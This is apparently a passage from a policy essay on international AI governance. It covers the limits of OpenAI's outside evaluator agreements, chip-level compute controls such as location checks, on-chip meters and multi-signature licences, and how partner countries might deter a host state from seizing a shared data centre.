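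These agreements are narrower than Altman's pledge. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them but pointed out that they are short, that the evaluators cannot read staff's internal messages, and that no evaluator will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo has four months and may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce has six weeks and may not publish results about unreleased models. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the programme a retreat from the pledge. They had a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their claim.

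Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the teams' members and chooses which employees they may interview. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) It also reports that three outside researchers had only six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

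More access would not solve every problem. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators and developers consider current tests far from sufficient to ensure that AI always behaves as people intend. Tests of a model in one setting may reveal little about how it behaves in another, and tests of many agents working together are even less reliable.

By early December, Amodei had published a second essay with a five-part plan for AI legislation, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. OpenAI had released figures on how well successive models predict text and suggested that the figures could help the industry judge its pace. Both steps give outsiders more information, but evaluators and foreign governments still have no vote on any training run.

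### What chips could enforce

A vote binds the host only if the host cannot easily run the machines without it. Several engineers have therefore proposed building the rules into chips and data centres. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the proposals published up to April 2026, sorted them into 20 mechanisms and rated how ready each one was. The table lists some of these mechanisms.

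| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Works now | Billing records of cloud companies; power meters; visits by inspectors; export controls; refusing a cloud customer |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Location checks by software; a register of chips; identity checks on customers |
| Needs research | Meters on the chip; proof of how a developer trained a model; licences that chips enforce; remote shutdown |
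| Only an idea | Training that cannot start until several parties have signed |

A location check measures how long a chip takes to respond to a coded message from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the response arrives within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. A few dozen servers could cover the world, and Ansari cites an estimate that this would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has secure hardware that could produce the responses.

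Some usage records are already available, because cloud companies know which chips a customer rented, for how long and how much power they drew. Computer programs have used such data to distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions. If training is rare, however, most alarms at that accuracy could be false. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 jobs are AI training and the program is wrong about 5% of jobs of either kind. It will correctly flag 95 jobs and wrongly flag 495, so only about one alarm in six will be real. Inspectors could use these alarms to decide where to look first, but not to prove a violation.

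A meter on the chip would count the operations it performs. One design uses up to 10,000 small security blocks per chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would have at most 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. A regulator would renew the allowance by sending a signed licence, and the chip would stop or slow down if the allowance ran out. In a similar proposal, a chip whose licence expired would run at 1% of its normal performance. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so licensing a chip's functions has a commercial precedent.

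Under a three-of-five rule, the chip would accept a licence only with three valid signatures. Nobody has built a prototype. The designers would have to decide who keeps the signing keys, how to choose the signatories, and what happens if one of them doesn't respond. Hardware-enforced licences for a single regulator are somewhat closer to being usable, but still need research before they could withstand a state that holds the chips.

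Ansari does not think such hardware has to be tamper-proof. He compares it to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and aims to ensure that interference leaves evidence an inspector can find. This would help a coalition discover that a host had broken the rules, though the discovery might come too late.

Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are mostly the least mature. On-chip meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough, a total of 5.5 to 8 years. If work began in 2026, they would be ready between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari estimates that by about 2032, or 2036 at the latest, chip-making may have spread to so many places that nobody could require all manufacturers to include the meters. These dates are rough, and the maturity ratings are one researcher's reading of published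 work.

The second stage could go faster than he expects. If the world's stock of AI computing kept tripling every year and every new chip had a meter, chips without one would provide only a ninth of the total after two years. A coalition could then know what most of the world's computing was doing without replacing the old chips.

### Easier to inspect, harder to escape

Concentration makes shared control more practical. An inspectorate that can make 200 visits a year could visit each of 20 sites ten times a year, but each of 1,000 sites only once every five years. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made chips using processes below 14 nanometres, a class that includes all advanced chips. Officials could register each AI chip before it left the factory, much as the IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material. If a hundred countries made their own chips, a single country that stayed out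 of the scheme could supply everyone who wanted to avoid registration.

The countries that design and make the chips would gain the most from such a scheme. They could decide what the meter counts and who signs the licences, and a country that disliked the terms could refuse only by going without chips. Ansari warns that many states will find it unacceptable if a few chip-producing countries can disable machines remotely. The IAEA, by contrast, works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off a reactor remotely.

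Supporters of inspection would also have a reason to keep chip manufacturing concentrated. A new chip factory in India would benefit the country but add another site to monitor, and Ansari argues for urgency on the grounds that the opportunity closes as chip-making spreads. A safety treaty could then make the dependence of countries in the Compute South and Compute Desert permanent. The pressure might also backfire. In a game-theoretic model that Ansari cites, very strict export controls speed up the development of a rival's own chip industry, which is roughly what happened with Ariane.

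Sharing the signatures would reduce this problem only if the importing countries held enough of them. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already coordinate many of their controls on chip-making machines. The table of voting rules shows that if they were three of the five signatories and voted together, everyone else would have no more protection than under a single government. Two signatories from chip-making countries and three from importers would be safer for the importers, but the chip-making countries would have to accept that they could be outvoted.

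### If the host seizes the building

The host country can still seize the data centre, whatever its partners have voted. It might not need to send police. The June 2026 order required a licence for Anthropic's own foreign staff, so a host could use export law to shut its partners out of a joint project while the machines kept running.

Something like this happened in the nuclear industry. In the 1970s Iran acquired an indirect 10% share in Eurodif, a company with several European owners that enriched uranium at a plant in France, and lent about $1 billion for the plant's construction. After the 1979 revolution Iran stopped its nuclear programme and its payments. When it later asked for its uranium, France refused to deliver any. The two governments settled the financial dispute in 1991 and Iran got its loan back with interest, but it never received the uranium. Iran had broken its own side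 of the contract, but its share of the company still gave it only a claim for money and no practical way to obtain the uranium.

**Hostage assets** are one possible restraint. The partners could hold some of the host's money or property and threaten to keep it. The host then loses by seizing the site if

G < π × H

where G is what it gains from the seizure, H is the value of the assets, and π is the probability that the partners would really keep them. With $200 billion at stake and an 80% chance, the host should not seize anything worth less than $160 billion. That easily protects an ordinary data centre, even a $30 billion one like the first phase of Stargate UAE. It would not protect a project that seemed about to produce superintelligence, which a government might value at many trillions. Threats to assets can fail for smaller prizes too. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion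 of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and Russia carried on with its invasion of Ukraine.

**Split components** would make the building less useful on its own. Partners abroad could hold the keys to the stored weights, sign the chip licences, or employ specialist staff whom the host would struggle to replace. If licences lasted a week, a host that broke with its partners could use the machines normally for at most seven days. But such licences rely on hardware that Ansari considers years away, and that hardware would have to withstand a government with unlimited access to the chips. Splitting the keys to the weights also protects only models that are in storage when the host takes control of the building.

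A third possibility is to put the sites in several countries, as CERN does on a small scale. If five countries each hosted a fifth of the machines, a host that seized its site would get only 20% of the computing, and an interrupted training run would take about 25% longer on the remaining 80%. This restraint needs no new technology, and unlike a frozen bank account, it leaves the partners with working machines. However, each extra site is another place where the weights could be stolen, and the benefit would be much smaller if all five hosts belonged to one alliance or depended on the same foreign operator.

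Finally, the host may depend on foreign suppliers. If the world's stock of AI computing tripled annually and nobody sold the host new chips, a seized cluster with 10% of that stock would have only about 1% two years later. For most countries, this dependence is probably the strongest restraint. It is weaker for the United States, which designs the leading chips itself, although it still needs Taiwan to make them and Dutch machines to print them. The restraint also works slowly, so a government that expected to gain a decisive advantage within six months would have little reason to worry about its chip supply two years later.
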